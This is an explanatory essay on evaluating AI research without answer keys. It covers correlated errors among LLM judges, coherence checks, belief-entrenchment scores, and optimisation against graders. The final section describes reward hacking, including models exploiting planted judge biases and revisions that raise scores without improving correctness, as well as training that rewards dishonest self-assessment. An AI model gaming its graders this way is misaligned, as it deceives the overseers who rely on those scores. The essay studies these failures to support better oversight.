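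Real graders usually have different detection and false-alarm rates, which adds unknowns. Three graders can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and the frequencies of those patterns give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: three detection rates, three false-alarm rates and the share of items that are faulty. Dawid and Skene's method starts by guessing the true labels, for instance from the majority vote. It uses those guesses to estimate each grader's error rates, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Hui and Walter's method needs only two graders, who judge two sets of items with different shares of faults. This gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided each grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

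The evaluator observes only how often each pattern of verdicts occurs. To work out the graders' accuracies from these frequencies, the evaluator must assume that the graders' errors are independent *given the truth*. Good graders' verdicts will still be related, because they respond to the same facts. But among the faulty items, a grader must be no more or less likely to miss the fault when another grader has missed it, and the same must hold for false alarms on the sound items. In both of the cases just described, the evaluator has exactly as many numbers as unknowns, so none are left over to test this assumption.

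### When graders are misled together

If two equally good graders agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, each is right 90% of the time, because both are right on 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose instead that 20% of the cases contain something that misleads both graders, such as a popular but invalid statistical test, and that they err independently on the rest, with accuracy *a*. They agree on every misleading case, so

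0.20 + 0.80 × (*a*² + (1 − *a*)²) = 0.82.

This gives an *a* of about 0.87. Since both graders are wrong on all the misleading cases, their overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.87, or only about 70%. Other shares of misleading cases fit the same 82% agreement:

| Cases that mislead both graders | Accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% | 80% |
| 20% | 87% | 70% |
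| 30% | 85% | 59% |

A larger sample wouldn't help distinguish these rows, because all four predict 82% agreement at any sample size. Adding a third grader of the same quality wouldn't help either if the same cases mislead all three. In every row, the three would be unanimous on 73% of cases, and the three-grader method would estimate each grader's accuracy at 90%. A fourth grader would give a faint signal, since two-against-two splits would occur on 6.1% of cases in the third row and 4.9% in the first. But the evaluator couldn't interpret that signal, because the verdicts would show exactly the same pattern if the special 20% were very easy cases that every grader gets right. Overall accuracy would then be about 90% instead of 70%.

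Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two graders give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 18% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 18%, so their average accuracy is at most 91%, whether or not their errors are correlated. The estimate of 90%, which assumed independence, is therefore close to the maximum.

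### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one public leaderboard with 71 models. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. This trend is a problem for evaluators, who will want to use the most capable models as graders.

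Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the resulting blind spot. If two graders wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two graders each accept 10% of false claims, both will accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent and 3.7% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. In tests of 15 openly available models on five datasets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

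In the example with 20% misleading cases, the correlation between the graders' errors is 0.57. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for every pair among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, so the example is close to the most correlated pairs. At the average correlation, two equally good graders who agree on 82% of yes-or-no cases would each be right about 82% of the time, rather than the 90% expected if their errors were independent.

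Kohli converts the average correlation φ into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* judges,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

This number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges one adds. The same arithmetic applies to ten studies that share a method. The nine models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If they had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method and a scheme that weights judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

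This test used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the difficulty of the items doesn't explain everything, because the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes. A second test, in which models chose the better of two answers, also gave about two effective votes for nine judges.

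AI reviewers of research show the same pattern. Baumann and colleagues found that the scores of two AI reviewers correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. An evaluator who chose the panel with the most internal agreement would choose the AI panel, whether or not it was better.

Running the same grader again adds even less, since it has the same misconceptions every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined sets of 50 answers from the same model to hard science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would do better on these questions, but the result is a reason for caution about methods that rely on repeated checking, such as ScalePRM.

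### Favouring similar models

Shared errors also make graders unfair. A judge marks a mistake as correct when it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B judged that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and that Llama-3.1-70B was right 67% of the time. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company, as King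 and Worthington did, therefore reduces this bias but may not remove it.

Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found judges biased towards their own output, although a model may also prefer its own work because that work is better. The finding of bias is a reason for caution about GPT-6-Astra's honesty record in the study by Lee and colleagues, where it was both a grader and one of the models graded.

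### Different models or different evidence

Choosing graders from different model families, as Kohli's panel of seven families already did, may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers that try to read from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the formula, about half of the joint errors came from the models' individual error rates, which changing families does not reduce. A more accurate second grader may therefore be a better choice than one from a different family.

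Giving the second grader different evidence may help more than using a different model family. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a system in which an OpenAI model carries out a study and Claude Opus 5.5 reviews it. The reviewer recomputes the results from a copy of the records before writing its report. In all five runs, it found problems of interpretation, which the first model then fixed. Recomputing the results can show that both models are wrong, even where a second reading of the paper might only repeat their shared assumptions. But five runs without a comparison group can't separate the benefit of recomputation from that of using a different model.

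An evaluator can also look for shared errors directly, by asking each grader about a claim and its opposite. If both graders accept that method A beat method B and also that B beat A, the evaluator can tell that they share an error without knowing which method won. Suppose two graders both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The evaluator can count those 6, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor, and knows that the graders share at least that many errors. The check misses the other 4 because at least one grader rejected the true claim and so didn't contradict itself. It is least useful for graders that rarely contradict themselves, because it misses nearly all of their shared errors.

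### A small sample of expert labels

A few trusted labels can do what more graders can't. Suppose a grader passes 78% of 10,000 reports. Experts mark a random 200 of them without seeing the grader's verdicts (unlike the experts who checked Corral's annotations). The grader passes 80% of this sample and the experts pass 66%. The corrected estimate for all the reports is

78% + (66% − 80%) = 64%.

This removes the grader's average bias, whatever its cause, but it doesn't save much expert work. If the grader and the experts disagree on 40 of the 200 reports, the estimate has a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the expert labels alone. Adding the grader's 10,000 verdicts therefore improves the estimate only about as much as adding 50 more expert labels would. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that, when a judge is no more capable than the model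 it evaluates, no correction of this sort can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't show which of the passed reports are bad. It may not carry over from one AI system to another, because graders are more lenient towards some models than others. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating separately for each pair of grader and evaluated model.

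Labels are especially valuable on cases where the graders agree. In the worked example, 99% of the agreed verdicts are correct if the graders' errors are independent, but only 74% are correct if a fifth of all cases mislead both graders. Experts who checked 20 agreed cases at random would usually find no errors in the first situation and about five in the second. Evaluators tend to send experts the cases where graders disagree instead. That is a sensible way to fix individual verdicts, but it never exposes errors the graders share.

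All of this assumes the experts are right. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, the correction moves the estimate towards the experts' view, including any mistakes they share. If the AI graders learned the same mistake from human writing, even the check on agreed cases will miss it.

### Reporting the disagreement

When experts differ because they have different standards, averaging their scores hides the most useful information. A paper that four reviewers each score 5 out of 10 has the same average as one that two score 9 and two score 1, but the second may report an important result with a contested method, and a reader would want to know what the dispute is about. Evaluators can keep the separate verdicts, show the split on each criterion, and identify which disagreements are about checkable facts.

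For questions with a right answer, an evaluator should report how often the graders disagreed, because that rate sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. Any claim that their accuracy is close to that limit needs support from labels or some other check on the work itself.

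## Can reasoning be checked for coherence when the truth is unknown?

When a reasoner contradicts itself, we know it has made a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer, just as we know at least one grader is wrong when two disagree. Suppose that, before the 2026 football World Cup, a model gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. A team must get through the group stage to win, so at least one of those numbers was wrong, however Argentina played.

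*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) presents a general test for coherence. The evaluator finds questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way. If they aren't, at least one answer is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays so far above human level that no person can judge whether its evaluation of a position is correct. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so Leela's evaluation shouldn't change either. In 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, some rotation or reflection changed the evaluation by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). A search designed to provoke inconsistencies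 found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so a low failure rate may only mean that the search missed them.

### Betting against a forecaster

Probabilities allow stricter checks. A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that this is true exactly when nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate models without an answer key. The evaluator treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets and calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

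Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. One set of answers gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. A bettor can therefore buy a third of a unit on each of the separate events and sell a third of a unit on the combined one. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, which leaves

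profit = (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 = 0.011

per unit staked. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

Coherence depended a good deal on the wording of the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the requester's phone battery was at 70%. Nearly all the incoherence disappeared when the model received all 14 questions at once. A model that sees the questions together can make its numbers add up without making them more accurate, so asking them in separate sessions is the better test.

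### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten logical relations. It used questions about events whose outcomes had since become known, and compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

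| Relation | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten relations combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A second way of measuring inconsistency raised the combined figures to 0.85 and 0.66. The individual checks vary so much that an evaluator who used only one could reach very different conclusions depending on which one they picked.

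In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues object to testing consistency on questions with known answers, because stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues' results suggest that ability isn't the whole explanation, since error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. But they tested few forecasters, and the difference is small.

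Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 models. But some of those models finished training after the stock returns were public, and a model that had memorised the returns would be perfectly coherent and perfectly accurate.

We learn more from changing a forecaster than from comparing different ones. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to remove the inconsistencies that particular checks had found. The adjusted answers did better on those checks, but not reliably better on other checks or in accuracy. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small model on about 50,000 questions drawn from the news, rewarding it only for accurate and well-calibrated answers. The model's long-term forecasts also became much more consistent. Training a model to forecast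 better therefore seems to make it more consistent, even though correcting inconsistencies in its answers doesn't seem to improve the forecasts.

### Predictable changes of belief

These checks compare a model's answers with one another and ignore how it reached them. The Martingale Score (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the reasoning itself.

It relies on the principle that a rational reasoner can't predict which way its own belief will move. If a reviewer is 80% sure that a paper deserves acceptance, and expects to be 86% sure after an hour's thought, then the reviewer already has reason to be 86% sure. Further thought may raise or lower the belief about any particular paper. But over many papers that start at 80%, the rises and falls should balance:

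E[final belief − starting belief | starting belief] = 0.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. (The third relation in the table above expresses the same principle for a single piece of evidence, B.)

To measure violations, He and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. The score *M* is the slope of that line:

*M* = Σ(Δ*ᵢ* − mean Δ)(*bᵢ* − mean *b*) / Σ(*bᵢ* − mean *b*)²,

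where *bᵢ* is the starting belief on question *i* and Δ*ᵢ* is the change. Take four questions:

| Starting belief | Final belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The mean starting belief is 0.5 and the mean change is 0. The numerator is 0.018 + 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.018 = 0.04 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so *M* is 0.2. The starting beliefs alone were enough to predict the direction of every change, because each belief moved further towards the side it was already on. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. A negative score means that beliefs predictably move back towards the middle, which also violates the principle.

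### What the models did

He and colleagues used three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the value-laden ones from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For paper review, the models read a paper's abstract and reviews and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept it. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the text and assigned a belief after every step.

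With step-by-step reasoning, the average scores were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for value-laden questions. Scores were positive for 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain. Each score is for a single step. If every step had the same slope around the same midpoint, five steps at 0.037 would compound to 1.037⁵ − 1 = 0.20, the amount of entrenchment in the worked example.

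The study also varied the instructions. One prompt told the models to argue only for their existing belief, and another told them to consider that they might be wrong. If the score measures entrenchment, the first prompt should raise it. The next table shows the published step-by-step scores, averaged over the six models.

| Instruction | Forecasting | Value-laden questions | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
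| Argue only for the existing belief | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Consider being wrong | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The score changes as expected in forecasting and hardly changes on value-laden questions. In paper review it changes in the wrong direction, because three of the six models got negative scores when told to stick to their beliefs. The reported average of 0.086 seems to have been calculated without the minus signs, since the published scores average 0.057 with them.

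### The link to accuracy

To validate the score, He and colleagues compared its absolute value with the Brier score across combinations of model, prompt and reasoning method. They describe the correlation as strong. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. Forecasts with typical entrenchment were therefore worse than answering 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

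The prompts may explain some of this association. A third of the combinations used a prompt to argue for only one side, which would probably make a model both more entrenched and less accurate. The association still held when He and colleagues controlled for the prompt, and for the model, domain and reasoning method in turn.

The evidence is weaker outside forecasting. One passage of the paper reports a positive correlation in every setting with known outcomes, but the limitations section says the study doesn't demonstrate one for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy. Value-laden questions had the highest scores but have no outcomes to compare those scores with. Using the score on these questions means assuming that a link found on checkable questions carries over to them.

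### What a score of zero can hide

A reasoner that never changes its mind gets a perfect score, because every change is zero and so is the slope. A companion test from economics has the same flaw. According to *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), a rational person's beliefs should on average move by as much as their uncertainty falls. If movement is the squared change in a belief *b* and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), the worked example fails this test, because uncertainty falls by 0.022 while beliefs move by only 0.002. But someone who ignores all evidence passes, because both numbers are zero.

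Errors in measuring the starting beliefs also matter. If the judge reads a starting belief as higher than it was, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will seem to have fallen. This pushes the slope down. When the true starting beliefs have variance σ² and the judge's errors are independent with variance τ²,

measured score = (*M*σ² − τ²) / (σ² + τ²).

In the worked example σ² is 0.05. If the judge is typically off by 0.1, τ² is 0.01 and the measured score is (0.2 × 0.05 − 0.01) / 0.06 = 0, so the score no longer shows the entrenchment. A perfectly rational reasoner would score −0.17. Errors of this kind can't explain the positive scores He and colleagues found, but they make scores near zero hard to interpret, and most scores for debates about forecasts are near zero. One remedy is to have the judge read each starting belief twice, independently, and use one reading as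 the predictor and the other to calculate the change. The example would then score 0.17.

A more basic difficulty is that the judge reports its own beliefs rather than those of the model that wrote the reasoning. Its instructions ask what it believes as an independent observer, before it reads any reasoning and again after each step. The score therefore measures how the text changes a reader's belief. A judge that starts at 60% for acceptance and reads a one-sided case for rejection will lower that estimate, even if the model that wrote the case never changed its view. This may be why the scores for paper review went the wrong way.

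He and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of two people and found correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. This is good agreement on the level of each belief, but the score depends on changes of a few percentage points, and raters who agree on levels could easily disagree about changes that small.

### What a high score doesn't prove

Reasoning can entrench a belief and still make it more accurate. Suppose that, in the worked example, events with a starting belief of 0.2 happen 14% of the time, those with 0.4 happen 38% of the time, and so on. The final beliefs are then exactly right on average, and the starting beliefs were too cautious.

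The reasoner's assumptions may also be at fault. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) discusses work on people who apply the rules of probability correctly but are mistaken about where their evidence comes from. For example, a reviewer who treats three colleagues' reports as independent, not knowing that they conferred, will react too strongly to them. Over many papers, that reviewer's beliefs will tend to move predictably towards the middle.

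Even a reliable Martingale Score couldn't show whether a particular paper is well reasoned. On any one question, the evidence may fully justify moving from 80% to 86%, and only a pattern of such shifts across many questions is suspicious. The score is therefore better suited to deciding how far to trust a system than to grading its individual reports.

### Controlling the evidence

An evaluator has to control what a reasoner reads to detect whether it ignores evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They then revealed up to 16 related experimental results one at a time and asked for the probability of the hypothesis after each. All the models passed the basic test of becoming, on average,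 more confident after supporting results and less confident after contrary ones.

The same design allows a check that doesn't require knowing the outcomes, because a fixed set of results should lead to the same belief whatever order they are read in. The researchers trained three versions of an open model on such questions. The most accurate, with a Brier score of 0.177, was also the most biased towards the results it read first, by the equivalent of changing the odds by a factor of about 1.26. An evaluator who chose the most consistent of the three would therefore have rejected the best forecaster.

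Igoe and colleagues also tested whether a supporting and a contrary result together shift a belief by the sum of their separate effects. The most accurate version did worst on this test too, but it is a weaker test of coherence because the effects need to add up only if the two results are independent given whether the hypothesis is true, and the results of related experiments often aren't.

### Coherent and wrong

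Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is absurd, but no bettor can find a contradiction in it. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything also passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. Andrews points out that if a set of probabilities passes de Finetti's test, no further test of those same answers can show them to be incoherent. But passing shows only that the answers fit some possible set of beliefs, which could be arbitrary.

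Research can be coherent and still wrong. Suppose an agent's code swaps the labels of the treated and untreated patients in a trial of a harmful drug. The tables, calculations and conclusion could all agree, and the agent could weigh its results without error, yet the paper would report that the drug helps. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the labels with a source outside the agent's account, such as the hospital's list of who received the drug.

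Failing a logical check is much more informative than passing one. If a paper's probabilities contradict each other, the evaluator can send it back without knowing which probability is wrong, but a paper with consistent probabilities may still be entirely wrong.

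## What happens when work is optimised to please the grader?

A laboratory that has tested a grader will usually want to use its scores to keep the best of several reports or to train the agent that writes them. Either use changes the work that reaches the grader. Error rates measured beforehand may then no longer apply, because selection and training both favour reports that the grader overrates.

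### Picking the best of *N*

Suppose an agent writes *N* reports on the same question and the laboratory keeps the one with the highest score. True quality averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The score is true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10. True quality and the error both follow a bell curve.

| Reports written | Average score of the chosen report | Its average true quality | Overrated by |
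|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 22.9 |

Selection still yields better reports here. But quality and error vary equally, so half of every gain in the score is error, and the laboratory overrates its chosen report more when it has more reports to choose from.

Rare faults are more dangerous. Suppose one report in 100 contains invented results that the grader mistakes for excellent ones, so such a report always gets the top grade. If the laboratory picks the top-graded of N reports, the chance that it picks one with invented results is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 10% with ten reports, 63% with 100 and almost 100% with 1,000. A test on randomly chosen reports would find the problem in only about 1% of them.

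Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. A model makes many attempts, and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of repetitions, a trick that was once a rare accident can become common. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a way to study this by planting known biases in the judge, much as other researchers plant faults in the work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that in one such experiment, models learned to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six runs.

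Many graders work from a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ways this can fail. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. A better judge fixes only the first. According to *Checking the Checkers*, when a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% during training. The share didn't rise with a strong judge, but on 78.4% of prompts, judges working without the rubric still preferred the model as it was before training.

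### A checker for the checker

One response is to train the grader better. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues describe how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, with a model as the grader. A proof often has no final answer to check against a key, so the grader, which they call a verifier, has to judge the reasoning.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof, listing any faults, and then gave its own score. Its reward was

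reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This formula doesn't take the verifier's analysis into account. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 because it left out a case, the verifier could report an algebra mistake that isn't there, also give 0.5, and earn the full reward. It would reach the right score by unsound reasoning, like the pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by deleting the sixes.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the proof and the verifier's analysis, then checks whether the named faults exist and whether they justify the score. They trained it on a set of the verifier's analyses that experts had rated. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which runs from 0 to 1. The verifier would now receive no reward for reporting the imaginary algebra mistake, provided the meta-verifier detected that the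 mistake didn't exist.

The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs set aside for validation, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But these ratings came from the meta-verifier, whose ratings had also been part of the verifier's reward in training. Some of the gain may therefore be inflation of the kind in the table above. Expert ratings of analyses from before and after that training would have shown how much.

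The model that writes the proofs had a related problem. It tended to assess its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found faults in them. Shao and colleagues based 76% of its reward on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. If a proof is worthless, the model now receives up to 0.24 when it says so and nothing when it calls the proof correct.

However, "accurate" here means accurate according to the verifier and meta-verifier. Suppose a proof contains a subtle error that the verifier misses, so the proof scores 1. The training then discourages honesty, because a writer that calls the proof perfect can earn the full reward of 1, while a writer that points out the error and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88.

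As the proofs improved, people found their errors harder to spot, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof *n* times. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks that analysis *m* times, and a majority of the checks must confirm it. The lowest score from any analysis becomes the label if at least *k* confirmed analyses gave that score. If the checks confirm no faults, the label is 1. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

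Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier sometimes notices. If a single analysis finds a fault 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 analyses finds it is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. But, as in ScalePRM, repetition doesn't remove a mistake that the verifier makes every time, and here the next verifier learns that mistake from the labels.

The best evidence that the verifier withstood this optimisation comes from mathematics contests. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and rewrote the highest-scoring ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed 64 separate analyses. With 512 rewrites a round, that allows up to 8,256 candidates per problem, so the verifier had many chances to pass a flawed proof. Mathematicians then marked the winning proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and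 four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof.

High verifier scores therefore still meant good proofs after heavy selection, at least on these 24 problems. The paper's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is less convincing, because DeepSeek's own verifier marked the proofs and may favour the model trained against it.

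### Who checks the meta-verifier?

Adding a third model to check the meta-verifier, and a fourth to check the third, is useful only if each new model has an easier task than the one it checks or brings in new evidence. Meta-verification is easier than verification only for faults that an analysis has named, because confirming that line 12 divides by zero takes less skill than finding that mistake in a long proof. When the analysis reports no faults, finding out whether it missed one is as hard as checking the proof from scratch.

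DeepSeek's chain of checkers ultimately relies on human experts, who scored the early proofs and the early analyses. Their scores set what "rigorous" and "a real fault" mean for every later model. But those experts saw the work of earlier, weaker models, whereas the mathematicians who marked the contest solutions tested what the final system produced.

A meta-verifier may achieve little without expert ratings to learn from. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, that revises its solutions over many rounds using a verifier's comments. With an untrained verifier, the scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions did not change, so the revisions were exploiting the grader even though no model was being trained. Using GPT-5.2 as a meta-verifier to train the verifier had little effect. Training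 the verifier to imitate the comments of a copy that was shown the reference solution worked much better. On hard mathematics problems, this roughly doubled the share solved by the last round. The trained verifier works without reference solutions, but its training still depends on ground truth.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence. In mathematics, an expert can supply that evidence by reading the proof. For fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, the experts' own labels may contain errors that training then amplifies.

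### A grader trained to prefer experts

Good human work can sometimes take the place of an answer key. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this with scientific writing at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each acted as writer and judge. The judges preferred the AI's section to the expert original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When they used a standard rubric that a model had generated for the paper, the AI's section scored higher every time.

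Those rubrics mostly listed content the section should mention. They rewarded introductions that summarised the whole paper and penalised experts for details they had deliberately left out.

Li and colleagues then searched for rubrics that would reverse the result. A model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, and after each revision it received the human sections' scores relative to the AI ones. The search used only 13 papers, eight to make revisions and five to check them. On those five, the human sections began 4.2 points behind on average and led by 2.76 points at their peak. The new rubrics rewarded economy and a clear sense of what each section is for.

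This method assumes that the experts' sections are better, but that isn't guaranteed, as shown by the former editors who preferred AI reviews to human ones. If the assumption is wrong, the grader learns to recognise human writing rather than good writing. To test this, the researchers compared human-written papers of different quality with GPT-5.6's writing. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and badly written ones by 0.37, so the rubrics do seem to respond to quality. But even the badly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6, which would fit with the rubrics partly rewarding human style for its own sake.

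Next, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, to score well on the rubrics. After each round of training, they made a new rubric aimed at the remaining weaknesses. GPT-5.6, which hadn't been the judge during training, gave the final scores on a scale where the human originals get 10.

| | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 | Rubric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
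| After training on rubric 1 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After training on rubrics 1 and 2 | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for comparison | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model outscored the human experts on the rubric it had trained on but fell far below its starting point on the second. Part of that fall is due to the second rubric's design, because the researchers wrote it to expose this model's weaknesses. The third rubric is the fairest test of the final model because the model never trained on it, and there its score improved from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. Eight of the ten models in the study also outscored the human experts on the second rubric, so a rubric designed to expose one model's faults may not expose another's.

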